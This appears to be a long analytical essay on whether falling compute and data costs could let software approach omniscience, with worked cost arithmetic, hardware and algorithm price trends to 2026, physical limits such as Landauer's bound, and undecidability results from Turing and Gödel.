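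The theorem also partly supports people who stress the limits. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and that missing data and unpredictability make this very hard in practice. They expect reliable long-term planning only in areas where an agent can learn how things work, and they think it will often have to learn by acting in the real world, in real time.

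### Asking about one task at a time

Genewein and colleagues state that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list six kinds of limit. Fundamental physics restricts how fast and how much a computer can calculate. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to build. Measurements are imprecise and knowledge is incomplete. Some problems take too many steps to solve, and others are logically impossible to solve by any method.

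They warn that this list rarely settles whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. The physical limits, for instance, include the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but nobody knows how many bits finding a cure for ageing would require erasing. Limits on the number of steps usually concern the worst case, and a good approximation in an ordinary case may take far fewer. Computer scientists know no fast method that always finds a protein's lowest-energy shape, even in simplified models, but AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of real proteins well.

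In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei suggests a more practical question, based on the economic idea of marginal returns. He asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and what else the task needs. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. The limits he lists include slow experiments, missing data, systems that are too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around some of these over time, such as by designing faster experiments.

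The benefit of greater intelligence varies greatly from task to task. It would barely help to predict the thirtieth bounce of a pinball, but it could help enormously with a mathematical proof. Developing a drug against ageing falls in between, since a better scientist could choose far more promising molecules but could not speed up the trials.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for this kind of analysis in engineering detail. For example, it asks how much sooner many AIs with human abilities could develop nanotechnology, first at human speed and then at a hundred times that speed. It holds up as a model a study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who started from a published design for a self-replicating space probe and a procedure for taking planets apart. They calculated that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the entire reachable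 universe. Epoch AI could think of only one public example that adds explicit assumptions about AI, which is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build.

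## Marginal cost, total cost and what "in the limit" can mean

The reader who told Wentworth that no finite computer could hold the universe also argued that nobody would get unlimited computers for free, even if the marginal cost of processing and storage approached zero, because "marginal costs rise with scale". A planet-sized computer would still be extremely expensive.

Wentworth replied that *Alignment as Translation* claims only that software approaches omniscience in the sense that e^(−*x*) approaches zero as *x* grows, without reaching it for any finite *x*. The critic answered that cost can't fall like e^(−*x*) either, because hardware gets more expensive once the resources used to produce it become scarce. To show the difference, the critic posted pictures of exponential decay and a marginal cost curve.

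Wentworth objected that a marginal cost curve describes a single moment, whereas the long run depends on how the whole curve moves. In Wentworth's example, Moore's law, the curve for compute is U-shaped at any given time, but the cost of compute halves about every 18 months. The critic's last reply was that this holds only "until you hit a hard limit, like lack of resources".

So the critic began with how much somebody buys, and Wentworth with when they buy it. Total cost depends on both.

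### A rising curve can still fall

As a factory makes more disk drives, the cost of making one more falls at first, as workers and machines settle into a large run, and stays low while the factory has spare capacity. Then it rises, because the maker has to pay for overtime, bring old machines back into use and outbid other firms for materials. Eventually the maker can't produce any more drives without another factory.

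The cost of adding data storage was rising in 2026. In June, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), of the market research firm IDC, reported that the prices of solid-state drives, hard disks and memory chips were all rising from one quarter to the next. Businesses kept buying, and revenue from their purchases of external storage systems was 33.6% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, partly because buyers seemed to be ordering early (Yezhkova and Seminara, 2026). In *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights*, IDC predicts that new manufacturing capacity from 2028 will stop prices from rising but not lower them.

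Wentworth could accept all this as a description of 2026. Suppose that the first unit of compute costs $1, the second $2, the third $3 and so on. If *c*(*n*) is the marginal cost of the *n*th unit, the total cost of *N* units is the sum

*C*(*N*) = *c*(1) + *c*(2) + … + *c*(*N*).

If the first unit costs $1, the second $2 and so on, ten units cost $55 and a hundred cost $5,050. Suppose every cost halves every 18 months. After 15 years, each cost has been divided by 1,024, so a hundred units cost $4.93. The hundredth unit still costs a hundred times as much as the first, but it now costs less than ten cents. Wentworth is right that, for any fixed number of units, a rising marginal cost curve is compatible with a total cost that falls towards zero over time.

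The rise in cost from one unit to the next matters more if people want more compute as it gets cheaper. A buyer who doubles the order each time prices halve pays $55 for 10 units, then $105 for 20, $205 for 40 and $405 for 80. If every unit in an order cost the same, the bill would stay level.

### Price floors and hard limits

Now suppose the world has enough material for only a thousand units. The curve becomes vertical at a thousand. Cheaper manufacturing lowers the curve to the left of that point but doesn't move the point, so a task that needs 1,001 units is impossible at any price. The critic's last reply was about this kind of limit. Wentworth's argument about the moving curve doesn't answer that reply, because the argument depends on the curve being able to keep falling at every quantity.

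A price floor works more gradually. Suppose a unit costs $1, of which 99 cents is manufacturing and one cent is energy. If the manufacturing cost halves every 18 months and the energy cost stays the same, the unit costs 1.1 cents after 15 years and 1.0001 cents after 30. The price keeps falling but never goes below one cent. With a floor of *c* per unit, the total cost of *N* units is at least *cN*, so a million of these units will never cost less than $10,000.

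The floor may also rise. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) argues that when production becomes nearly free, the lasting profit goes to whoever owns the scarce input, such as energy. If cheap computers increased demand for electricity enough, the floor could go from one cent to two.

Whether a floor on the cost per bit matters depends on the size of the task. At a floor of 10⁻³⁰ dollars per bit, memory for the 4 × 10²⁸ bits needed to describe the air in the room would cost four cents. Memory for one bit per atom of the Earth, or 10⁵⁰ bits, would cost 10²⁰ dollars, which is nearly a million years of the world's present economic output.

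### The order of the two limits

Even without a floor, "in the limit" can lead to opposite answers. In this example, every unit has the same price, which starts at $1 and halves every 18 months (figures are rounded).

| Units bought | Today | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 0.1 cents | 0.0001 cents |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 | 0.1 cents |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1 |

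Along each row the total falls towards zero, and down each column it grows without end. In symbols, the total is *N*e^(−*kt*) dollars, and

lim(*N*→∞) lim(*t*→∞) *N*e^(−*kt*) = 0, but lim(*t*→∞) lim(*N*→∞) *N*e^(−*kt*) = ∞.

The order of the limits matters because the inner one is evaluated first. The cost of a fixed task approaches zero over time, while enlarging the task at a fixed date eventually pushes the cost past any budget. If the task grows while the price falls, the result depends on which changes faster. The diagonal of the table shows that a buyer who wants a thousand times as much every 15 years keeps paying about $1.

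*N* grows quickly as more detail is required. A weather model divides the air into cells, and making the cells ten times narrower in all three directions requires a thousand times as many. At Wentworth's rate, a fixed budget for memory could pay for that improvement every 15 years. The model would also have to take about ten times as many steps to cover each day, so a fixed budget for processing would need about 20 years to pay for the same improvement.

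Quantum mechanics sets a smallest cell worth counting, so a perfectly detailed model of any finite region needs a finite number of bits. If the cells could shrink forever, such a model would never become cheap. The limit on cell size helps Wentworth's case because it makes modeling the Earth a fixed task, and the remaining question is how long the price of that task would take to fall.

### Ninety halvings

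I-Connect007's *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (2019) gives IDC's forecast that the world would have 11.7 zettabytes of storage in 2023. A zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes, so this is 9.4 × 10²² bits, or roughly 10²³. A model of the Earth with one bit per atom needs 10⁵⁰ bits, which is 10²⁷ times as many.

If spending stays constant, the price of a bit has to fall by the same factor of 10²⁷, which takes about 90 halvings (log₂ 10²⁷ ≈ 89.7). At 18 months per halving, that would take about 135 years.

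Most of the inputs barely affect this figure. If the estimate of today's storage is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by five years. A thousandfold increase in spending would bring it forward by only 15 years. The halving time matters much more. If storage costs halved every three years instead of every 18 months, the date would be 270 years from now. A snapshot of the air in the room would be affordable much sooner. At 18 months per halving, the budget that now pays for all the world's storage would cover it in about 28 years.

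So the main question is whether the price can keep halving for 135 years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested exponential price trends by pretending to stand at past dates and forecasting costs that they could then look up. They used 53 technologies and looked up to 20 years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost after τ years is about

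*K* √(τ + τ²/*m*),

where *K* measures the random variation from year to year and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ on its own represents new shocks, which add up over time, while τ²/*m* comes from misjudging the slope. With their figures for transistors (*K* = 0.24, *m* = 37), the forecast is typically off by a factor of about four after 20 years and several hundred after 135.

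An error by a factor of several hundred is small next to 10²⁷ and would move the date by only about 13 years. But the formula assumes that the process that lowered the price in the past will continue, and it can't show whether that process can last almost seven times as long as the longest forecast in the test. The sample also leaves out 13 technologies whose costs did not fall significantly.

Most of the 90 halvings in cost per bit would also have to come from something other than smaller bits. At a million atoms per bit, today's 10²³ bits occupy roughly 10²⁹ atoms, or ten tonnes of recording material. Shrinking each bit to a single atom would provide 20 halvings, or perhaps 35 if we count the casings, motors and circuits, which weigh far more than the recording layer. The finished memory would still need 10⁵⁰ atoms, which is more mass than there is in Venus. Most of the remaining halvings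 would have to come from cheaper matter, until the budget that now buys some tonnes of recording material could buy that much.

Raw materials have fallen in price much less than electronics. Farmer and Lafond report that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Machines that copy themselves might make matter far cheaper to process, but only while there was matter left.

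Lloyd wrote in 2000 that Moore's law "is a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and would break down at some point. He noted that two more decades of the trend would produce computers that worked at the scale of single atoms. More than two decades later, commercial computers are still far from that scale.

In *The Information Catastrophe*, Vopson (2020) estimates that people produce 7.3 × 10²¹ bits of data a year and extrapolates from that figure. The table shows how long the running total would take to reach 10⁵⁰ bits, and how long it would be before producing the data used as much power as the whole world uses now.

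| Growth in data per year | Years to 10⁵⁰ bits | Years to today's world power use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 110 |
| 20% | 340 | 246 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 918 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 4,500 |

In every row, power runs short before atoms do, even though Vopson assumes perfectly efficient equipment. The power dates are less certain than they look, because he applies Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit to every bit people produce. His count also includes data that people soon delete. Still, the calculation supports the critic's last reply, because as a trend continues, one resource can run short long before another.

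The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits computation, even for a civilisation that leaves its planet. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagine machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they find into energy and beam it home. At most about 1/64 of the energy now inside the horizon would arrive, because distant matter is moving out of reach and the beams lose energy on the way. The horizon also gives off very faint radiation, which sets a lowest practical temperature for the computer and therefore a minimum energy per bit. Dividing the energy that arrives by this minimum gives at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed over the whole future.

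They conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years for any civilisation. A count that started at one bit and doubled every 18 months would reach their limit in about that time. The Earth example takes only 135 years, so the expansion of the universe does not rule it out. A shortage of nearby matter and power is the more serious difficulty.

### What makes the price fall

In the formula e^(−*kt*), the cost of computing depends only on time. Another explanation for falling costs is that manufacturers improve with practice. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant proportion each time the total number ever built doubled. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that this pattern, known as Wright's law, and Moore's law can both be true if total production grows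 exponentially.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). For transistors, cost fell by 44% with each doubling of total production, and total production grew by about 79% a year. Together these figures imply that cost fell by 39% a year, which matches the directly measured rate. The two laws forecast about equally well, because production of most products had grown so smoothly that it was hard to separate the effect of practice from the effect of time.

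Total cost can grow without limit even as marginal cost falls towards zero. Suppose that the *n*th unit costs 1/√*n* dollars. The first costs $1, the hundredth costs ten cents and the millionth costs a tenth of a cent. But the first hundred units cost about $19 in total, the first ten thousand about $199 and the first million about $1,999. The critic is therefore right that a marginal cost near zero does not make unlimited computers free, even when marginal cost never rises with scale.

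More generally, if the *n*th unit costs *an*^(−*w*), with *w* between 0 and 1, the first *N* units cost roughly *aN*^(1−*w*)/(1 − *w*). Lafond and colleagues estimate *w* at 0.91 for hard disks. If that held throughout, producing 10²⁷ times as many bits as the world has ever made would cost about 250 times what it has spent on them so far. At constant yearly spending, this would take thousands of years instead of 135. With their estimate of 0.68 for memory chips, it would cost about 400 million times past spending.

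These numbers are uncertain. The hard-disk estimate comes from 19 years of data and could easily be off by 0.1, and if *w* were exactly 1, constant spending would keep the price falling exponentially. Lafond and colleagues also cite research that found large improvements in some technologies without much growth in production. But if the price falls because producers gain practice, Wentworth's curve moves only as long as people keep buying, and those purchases are part of the total cost.

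### Three claims about cheap computing

The exchange is easier to judge if one separates three claims that people often make in the same words.

One meaning of "in the limit" is that a fixed task becomes cheap. Computing a given weather forecast on a given grid costs much less than it did thirty years ago. Moore's law is good evidence for this.

A stronger claim is that for a task of any size, there is a date after which it costs less than a dollar. Past prices can't establish this, because prices would have to keep falling until even the largest task cost that little, without hitting a floor or being interrupted by a shortage.

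The strongest reading of "in the limit" is that, on some date, no task of any size costs more than a dollar. This is false whenever the price per unit is above zero. If a unit costs 0.0001 cents, a task that needs two million units costs $2.

The critic who denied that anyone could have infinite computers for free was arguing against the claim that every task is cheap at once. Wentworth had not made that claim about any actual date, and defended the weaker statement that "any fixed quantity" gets cheaper and cheaper. But the Moore's law example supports that statement only for tasks small enough to become cheap before the trend ends.

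For software to approach near-omniscience, any task must eventually take few resources to run, at least up to the size of a microscopic model of the world. Wentworth's near-omniscient software can answer arbitrary queries, and there is no limit to how large these can get. Somebody could ask about the weather tomorrow, in a year or in a million years, and each longer forecast takes more steps unless there is a shortcut. If people only ever asked a limited set of questions, there would be a largest task, and once that took few resources, all the others would too. With arbitrary queries, a computer could hold the complete model and still face queries that nobody has the resources to run.

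### What "approaches" leaves open

One commenter objected that the limit can't be reached, and someone agreed, replying that this is why people say "in the limit". The reply is correct about the phrase, but a limit doesn't specify how fast it is approached. For example, a price that halves every 18 months and one that halves every thousand years both approach zero.

In ordinary English, "approaches" doesn't specify how near something will get, either. A walker who leaves London for Edinburgh and stops for good in York has still approached Edinburgh. The quantity 1 + 1/*t* gets closer to zero as *t* grows but always stays more than 1 away. A price with a floor behaves the same way. If *Alignment as Translation* claims only that software gets closer to omniscience as compute gets cheaper, the critic's resource limit is no objection. If it claims that software gets as close as anyone likes,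 the limit is a decisive objection unless somebody can show that the price keeps falling.

Wentworth's method in *constraints and slackness as a worldview generator* needs only the weaker meaning of "in the limit", because the direction of a trend is enough to show which constraints are loosening. Forecasting what software will know also requires an estimate of how far the trend will go.

All the world's storage could now hold about 10⁻²⁷ of a model of the Earth that uses one bit per atom. After 30 years of price halvings at constant spending, that share would be a million times larger, but still only 10⁻²¹. After 120 years it would be about a thousandth, and the remaining 99.9% would arrive in the next 15 years. If the halvings stopped in year 120, the software would have room for only 0.1% of a complete model of the Earth, despite having approached one for over a century.

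## How far the prices of compute and data have fallen, and where they must stop

The estimate that a model of the Earth with one bit per atom would become affordable in 135 years assumed that the price of a bit halves every 18 months. But AI prices fall at very different rates depending on whether one measures the price of a chip or the price of an answer, and some rose in 2026.

### Chips, algorithms and answers

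Chips improve most slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. More recently, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. It found that performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (range 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An older Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that runs most AI, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021.

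Algorithms improve faster. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The compute needed to train a network as good as AlexNet, which set an image-recognition record in 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three each year. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of a factor of six for modern AI models.

The price of reaching a fixed score on an AI test has fallen fastest of all, because better chips, better algorithms, more efficient operation and price competition all lower it. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

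In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) repeats an example from Roodman's report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in advanced science, for about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 725-fold in under 18 months; at the average rate, it would have fallen about 45-fold.

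The table shows how long each rate would take to produce the 10²⁷-fold improvement that the model of the Earth needs.

| What improves | Gain per year | Years to 10²⁷-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, 2006–2021 | 1.3 times | 224 |
| Chip performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 1.5 times | 156 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 6 times | 35 to 57 |
| Price of a fixed test score | 5 to 13 times | 24 to 39 |

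Only the chip figures apply directly to storing a fine-grained model. The price of reaching a given test score falls when somebody finds a smaller program that answers the same questions, but a snapshot of the air in a room takes 4 × 10²⁸ bits even after the best possible compression. The model of the Earth would arrive within a generation if the 13-fold rate applied to it, but the recent rate for chips puts it more than 150 years away.

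Even the chip figures are only a rough guide, because they count operations, not stored bits, and the two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI's index of the capacity to run agents also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Better algorithms could still make a fine-grained model easier to run, if some of its steps can be skipped. They help much more with questions that don't need such a model, like how warm the room will be at six.

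### Cheaper units and bigger bills

Buyers have responded to cheaper computing by spending more. Epoch AI's sales data imply that they spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold over the same period, so buyers paid 16 times as much and got about 40 times as much computing.

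The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the cost of the largest run must grow about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

*The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* puts the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $750 billion. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel gave figures of about $600 billion for the biggest cloud companies and about $1 trillion for the whole supply chain.

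Electricity use rises with the spending. Leading chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Computing per dollar improves about as fast, so a dollar's worth of chips draws roughly as much power as before. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

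### When demand outran supply

Chips normally lose value when better ones arrive. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, yet The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in April 2026 that the price of renting one had risen by about 30% since November. Customers who could not get newer chips had turned to older ones. In October the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 and for the newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. It also raised one of its memory prices by 41%.

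The size of the increase depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median advertised price in mid-October was $3.53, well above what customers actually paid. Prices also move quickly. In late November the B300 cost $10.85 an hour after falling nearly 6% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

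Memory was perhaps the scarcest part of the supply chain. Nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and by April 2026 all three had sold most of that year's supply. A Micron executive had called the gap between demand and supply the most significant in 25 years in the industry. The same companies make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, where prices also rose.

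Electricity also got more expensive in some places. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen US states, including Virginia, paid power plants about $29 per megawatt per day to be available in the year from June 2024, and about $270 for the following year. Its market monitor attributed much of the increase to data centres.

The rent on a chip can rise even if the chip costs no more to make. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* starts with the usual case, in which marginal cost sets a price floor. A factory that spends $10 on each extra widget will keep selling widgets at any price above $10, even if it never recovers the cost of the building. AI chips cost so much more than the electricity they use that their owners run them all the time, so the real cost of using one is the value of the other work it could have done. Microsoft's cloud business, for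 example, grew more slowly than investors expected because Microsoft kept some GPUs for its own products.

The effect on a buyer is much the same, because anyone who wants a lot more compute at once has to outbid other buyers. This supports the critic who told Wentworth that marginal costs rise with scale. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) warns that rising chip costs could price out researchers and notes that new factories take years to build.

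But companies do build more factories. Nearly all AI chips pass through the Taiwanese company TSMC, which also joins them to their memory. Epoch AI cites industry estimates that TSMC's capacity for joining chips to memory grew from 13,000–16,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. This is the shift in the cost curve that Wentworth had in mind. The 2026 shortage shows how steep the curve can be for a year or two, but it is little evidence of where the curve will be in 2040.

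### Where chips must stop

Some of the recent gains can't be repeated. Halving the number of bits in each calculation roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common formats for AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Profit margins could also shrink, but only once. In Epoch AI's data, Google's best chip gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's, partly because Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes a large profit.

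Energy sets a more basic limit. A recent AI chip draws about 1,000 watts and does roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit calculations a second, so each takes about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. By Landauer's formula, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, that is enough to erase about 170 million bits at room temperature. A 16-bit multiplication passes through a few thousand logic gates, and if each gate erases about one bit, the chip uses tens of thousands of times the minimum energy.

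Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before they reach that minimum. Their transistors have to switch reliably despite random thermal motion, their wires lose energy whenever they carry a signal, and some current leaks through even when nothing is switching. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that chips of this kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that would take about 16 years.

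This gives a rough price floor for computing. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast put the rent for a gigawatt of AI computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would account for about $0.9 billion of that. If the chips and buildings became free and the same computing took a two-hundredth of the electricity, the electricity would still cost about 1/2,500 of today's rent. If prices kept falling at the recent rate for chips, they would reach this floor in about 20 years. After that, they could fall only if electricity became cheaper or computers worked differently.

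Software improvements also have a limit. Epoch AI points out that any output takes some minimum amount of computation, since a program needs at least about one operation to produce an original token (a word or part of a word). At $2.74 an hour, the 0.04 cents that GPT-5.6 Luna cost per question would rent an H100 for about half a second, in which the chip can do at most about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the whole question would take a single operation after 31 years, which is absurd, so progress at that rate must end sooner.

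Even a computer that used only Landauer's minimum energy to erase each bit would be expensive to run at the scale of atoms. At room temperature and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, erasing one bit would cost about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ dollars.

| Task | Bits erased | Cost of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the snapshot of the room's air once | 4 × 10²⁸ | $3 |
| Follow the air for one second, erasing one bit per collision | 4 × 10³⁶ | $300 million |
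| Overwrite the model of the Earth once | 10⁵⁰ | 8 × 10²¹ dollars |

The last figure is about 70 million years of the world's economic output at its present rate. Storing a snapshot of the room could one day be cheap, but simulating what the air does next would still be extremely expensive.

Reversible computing could avoid most of this energy loss. An ordinary chip throws away the energy of an electric charge each time it switches. A reversible chip would move the charge gradually and recover most of the energy for the next step. In the best-understood designs, switching ten times more slowly wastes about a tenth as much energy per step, but finishing the work in the same time would then take ten times as many chips.

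The raw material for memory also costs money. At one bit per atom, the memory for the snapshot of the room would weigh four tonnes, and its raw material would cost only $4,000 at a dollar a kilogram, roughly the price of steel. At today's million atoms per bit, the material would cost $4 billion, not including manufacturing. The material for the model of the Earth would outweigh Venus, and no market price applies to that much matter.

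### Data that became cheap and data that did not

The price of some data has fallen even faster than the price of computing. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 two decades later. The cost fell by more than 99% between 2003 and 2013 alone, according to Robeco's *Economic AI*, because modern sequencing machines read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once.

A genome holds about six billion bits, so sequencing one for $500 yields roughly 12 million bits per dollar. At that price per bit, an instrument that could read the microstate of the air in a room would cost about 3 × 10²¹ dollars per reading. Wentworth's argument depends on the price of information falling along with the price of compute, and even after the great success of genome sequencing, the price of information is still far too high to meet his premise.

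Satellite images became free for a different reason. The US government charged about $600 for an image from its Landsat satellites until 2008, when it made the images free. Copying an image costs almost nothing, but taxpayers still spend hundreds of millions of dollars on each new satellite. Each pixel in a typical Landsat image also covers a square 30 metres wide, so the image can't show whether a window is open.

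Other data stay expensive because collecting them takes people's time. A sequencer can read a patient's genome in a day or two, but finding out whether a drug helps that patient may take years of treatment and check-ups. A large trial of a new drug can cost tens of millions of dollars. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects the physical parts of research to advance proportionally less than the digital parts by the end of the decade.

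AI companies once got most of their data almost free, from the internet. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue writes that there are only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text. At 16 bits per token, that text would fit on about thirty 20-terabyte drives and is about a ten-trillionth of the information in the snapshot of the room. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that AI developers would be training models on all of this text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

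AI companies now pay for much of the data they need. willdepue estimates total spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and expects it to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. Much of the current spending pays experts to write difficult problems and check the answers. The facts that willdepue considers most valuable are in company files or people's heads, and many have never been written down.

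The price of such data may rise as AI improves. Suppose a system can do 99% of a job, and the records of a few rare cases would let it do the rest. Those records were worth little when the system could do only half the job, but now they would let a company automate all of it, so their owner can charge more. A reader of *A Stargate for Data* adds that many companies will refuse to sell, because their private knowledge sets them apart from competitors.

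Cheap compute can replace some of this data. Genewein and colleagues describe systems that learn by playing against themselves, practising in simulations, or searching at length for better answers and then training on what they find. This works well in chess, where the rules determine who has won, but less well where nobody can check the result. Models that simply train on their own output can get worse. Genewein and colleagues think the shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

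willdepue's reply to hopes of learning from less data is that no amount of efficiency can replace data that don't exist. Another reader mentions that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after a single electric shock, so the enormous appetite of today's models may be a flaw in their design. Both could be right, because even a system that learns from a single example needs somebody to record it.

### Ten years and a hundred

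Ten-year forecasts have reasonable support, since the tests by Farmer and Lafond covered periods of up to 20 years. If chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much performance in 2036. Epoch AI's range of growth rates gives 22 to 160 times, and a return to the slower pace of 2006–2021 would give 16 times. If storage per dollar also improved 54-fold, the money that pays for all the world's storage today would buy enough to hold about one seven-thousandth of a snapshot of the air in one room.

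Answers should become much cheaper than that. Genewein and colleagues assume that improvements in hardware and algorithms will together divide the cost of a given AI task by four each year. A task that costs a billion dollars today would then cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They caution that the most useful work may keep moving to larger models that need more compute, so people's bills may not shrink.

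The trend in spending is less likely to last. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. If it kept growing at that rate from its 2026 level of $750 billion, it would exceed the output of the world economy in less than six years.

No trend supports a forecast for a hundred years. If chips became 40% more energy-efficient every year for a century, they would improve about 400 trillion-fold, but Landauer's limit allows an improvement of only tens of thousands of times unless computers become reversible. Chips would reach that limit in a little over thirty years. Engineers may well have built good reversible computers by then, but we can't predict from the past prices of ordinary chips when they will or what such machines will cost.

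## Questions that cheaper computing does not make answerable

Forecasts of falling computing prices are useful only for questions that enough computing can answer. Some kinds of question have no general method of solution, no matter how much computing is available. Others have one, but the work grows so fast with the size of the question that cheaper computing hardly helps.

### Questions with no general method

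In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program P and use H to check whether P would stop when run on its own text. If H's answer was yes, D would loop forever, and if it was no, D would stop. When D ran on its own text, a yes would therefore make D loop forever and a no would make it stop. Either answer would be wrong, so H can't exist.

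Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem in 1931. Any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could check, leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved. Turing's argument explains why this holds for axioms that prove only truths. If every truth of the form "this program never stops" had a proof, a computer could run any program while searching through all possible proofs, and it would eventually find out whether the program stops, which Turing's argument about H shows is impossible.

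Neither theorem implies much about ordinary questions. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. "Will the window open by six?" has a time limit, so a simulation of the room only has to run until its clock reaches six. Real machines also have finite memory. A machine with ten bits of memory and no outside input has 1,024 possible states, so if it is still running after 1,024 steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. The same test works in principle for any real machine, so the question is decidable, but even for a laptop the test would take absurdly long.

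The theorem also doesn't prevent people from settling particular cases, even trillions of them. There are about 17 trillion Turing machines, Turing's simple model of a computer, with five internal states and two symbols. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished working out which of these stop when they start with a blank memory. The slowest one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Larger machines are much harder to settle. Mathematicians have designed machines with fewer than 750 states that stop only if the usual axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If the axioms don't contradict each other, Gödel's work implies that they can't prove such a machine runs forever.

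Questions about physical systems can be undecidable too. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a particle moving in three dimensions whose path simulates a Turing machine. No method can answer every question about where the particle eventually goes, even if its starting state is known exactly. But the digits of the particle's position encode the machine's memory, which requires unlimited digits, and quantum mechanics does not allow a real particle to have a position that precise.

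The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose thought Gödel's theorem showed that people can do mathematics that no machine can, because people can see that the unprovable statements are true. Critics reply that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove the narrower claim that an accurate and trusted AI system must fail on some problem that the people who trust it can solve. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate.

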